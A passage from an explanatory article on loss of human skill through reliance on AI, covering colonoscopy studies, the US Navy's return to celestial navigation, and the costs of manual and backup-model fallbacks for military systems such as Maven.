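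The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or season might explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused it.

A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI, but showed no clear lasting gain.

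The two studies are compatible with a small loss of skill, because the Norwegian figures are too uncertain to rule one out. The Norwegian doctors also typically did dozens of examinations or more after going back to working entirely without AI, so their average could hide a loss of skill at first that they then recovered from. A temporary loss would matter little to a hospital but a good deal to an army that lost its AI on the first day of a war.

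Neither study covers the more serious loss of skill when experienced people leave or new people never learn the older method. The doctors in both countries kept examining patients themselves, and the software only pointed out possible growths. An Army officer trained only on Maven has no older skill to use if Maven fails.

An armed force can recover a skill it has dropped, as the US Navy did with navigating by the stars. The Naval Academy removed its course on the subject in 1998 because GPS was easier and far more accurate. It brought the subject back in 2015 because it worried that an enemy might interfere with GPS. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so the knowledge had survived elsewhere in government. But the gap lasted 17 years, and a star sight gives only a rough position, which is enough to keep ships sailing safely but can't replace everything GPS does.

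### Practising without AI

American forces have long trained with GPS jammed, but no public report describes an exercise in which they switched off Maven's AI and measured how well the staff coped. They may have held one in secret. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence in March 2026 that the Pentagon was trying to maintain its AI users' skills, or even monitoring how the tools affected those skills. A former senior military official suggested that the rush to deploy AI might be why. Pierre Vandier, the French admiral in charge of NATO's modernisation, said that users must remain able to criticise what AI shows them.

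In a simple version of such an exercise, two similar teams could work on the same targeting problem, and one would lose its language model without warning partway through. Observers would record how many targets each team processed, how many it got wrong and how long the team that lost its model took to recover. In a later round, the organisers could leave the model running but make it give subtly false answers, and time how long the staff took to notice. The strength a dependent force has left when its AI fails is the most important invented figure in this debate, and the results would supply real numbers for it.

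### What a fallback costs

Keeping a second model is fairly cheap if it shares the work. If it handles a tenth of an office's real tasks, the main model's load falls by a tenth, so the total computing barely changes. The extra cost is mainly licences, testing and engineers. Having both models check every task is more expensive because it roughly doubles the computing.

Keeping people ready to take over requires far more resources than keeping another model ready. If output by hand rises in proportion to staff, the 20 soldiers who used Maven to match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 could do only about 1 percent of that work without it. Keeping a tenth of the old pace would take 200 trained people. Commanders are unlikely to keep 200 people idle as a backup, but these people could do other jobs and practise together one day a month. The practice would take about 5 percent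 of their working time, mostly in peacetime, and would not slow down a force whose AI was working.

The arrangement would be hardest to maintain during a war. The former official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks of fighting, planners start to run out of prepared targets and commanders demand more. Reserve staff would be an obvious choice to help, but reassigning them could leave the force without its fallback when it was using its AI most heavily.

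A military could limit the expense by keeping full manual teams only for decisions it can't reverse. *SoK* (2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, recommends limited AI authority and a human fallback for such actions. For other work, Maven's computer vision might be enough as a fallback. But a missile defence crew may have only seconds to act, which is too little time to do the calculations themselves. Their fallback has to be another automatic system, preferably a simpler one that shares as little as possible with the first.
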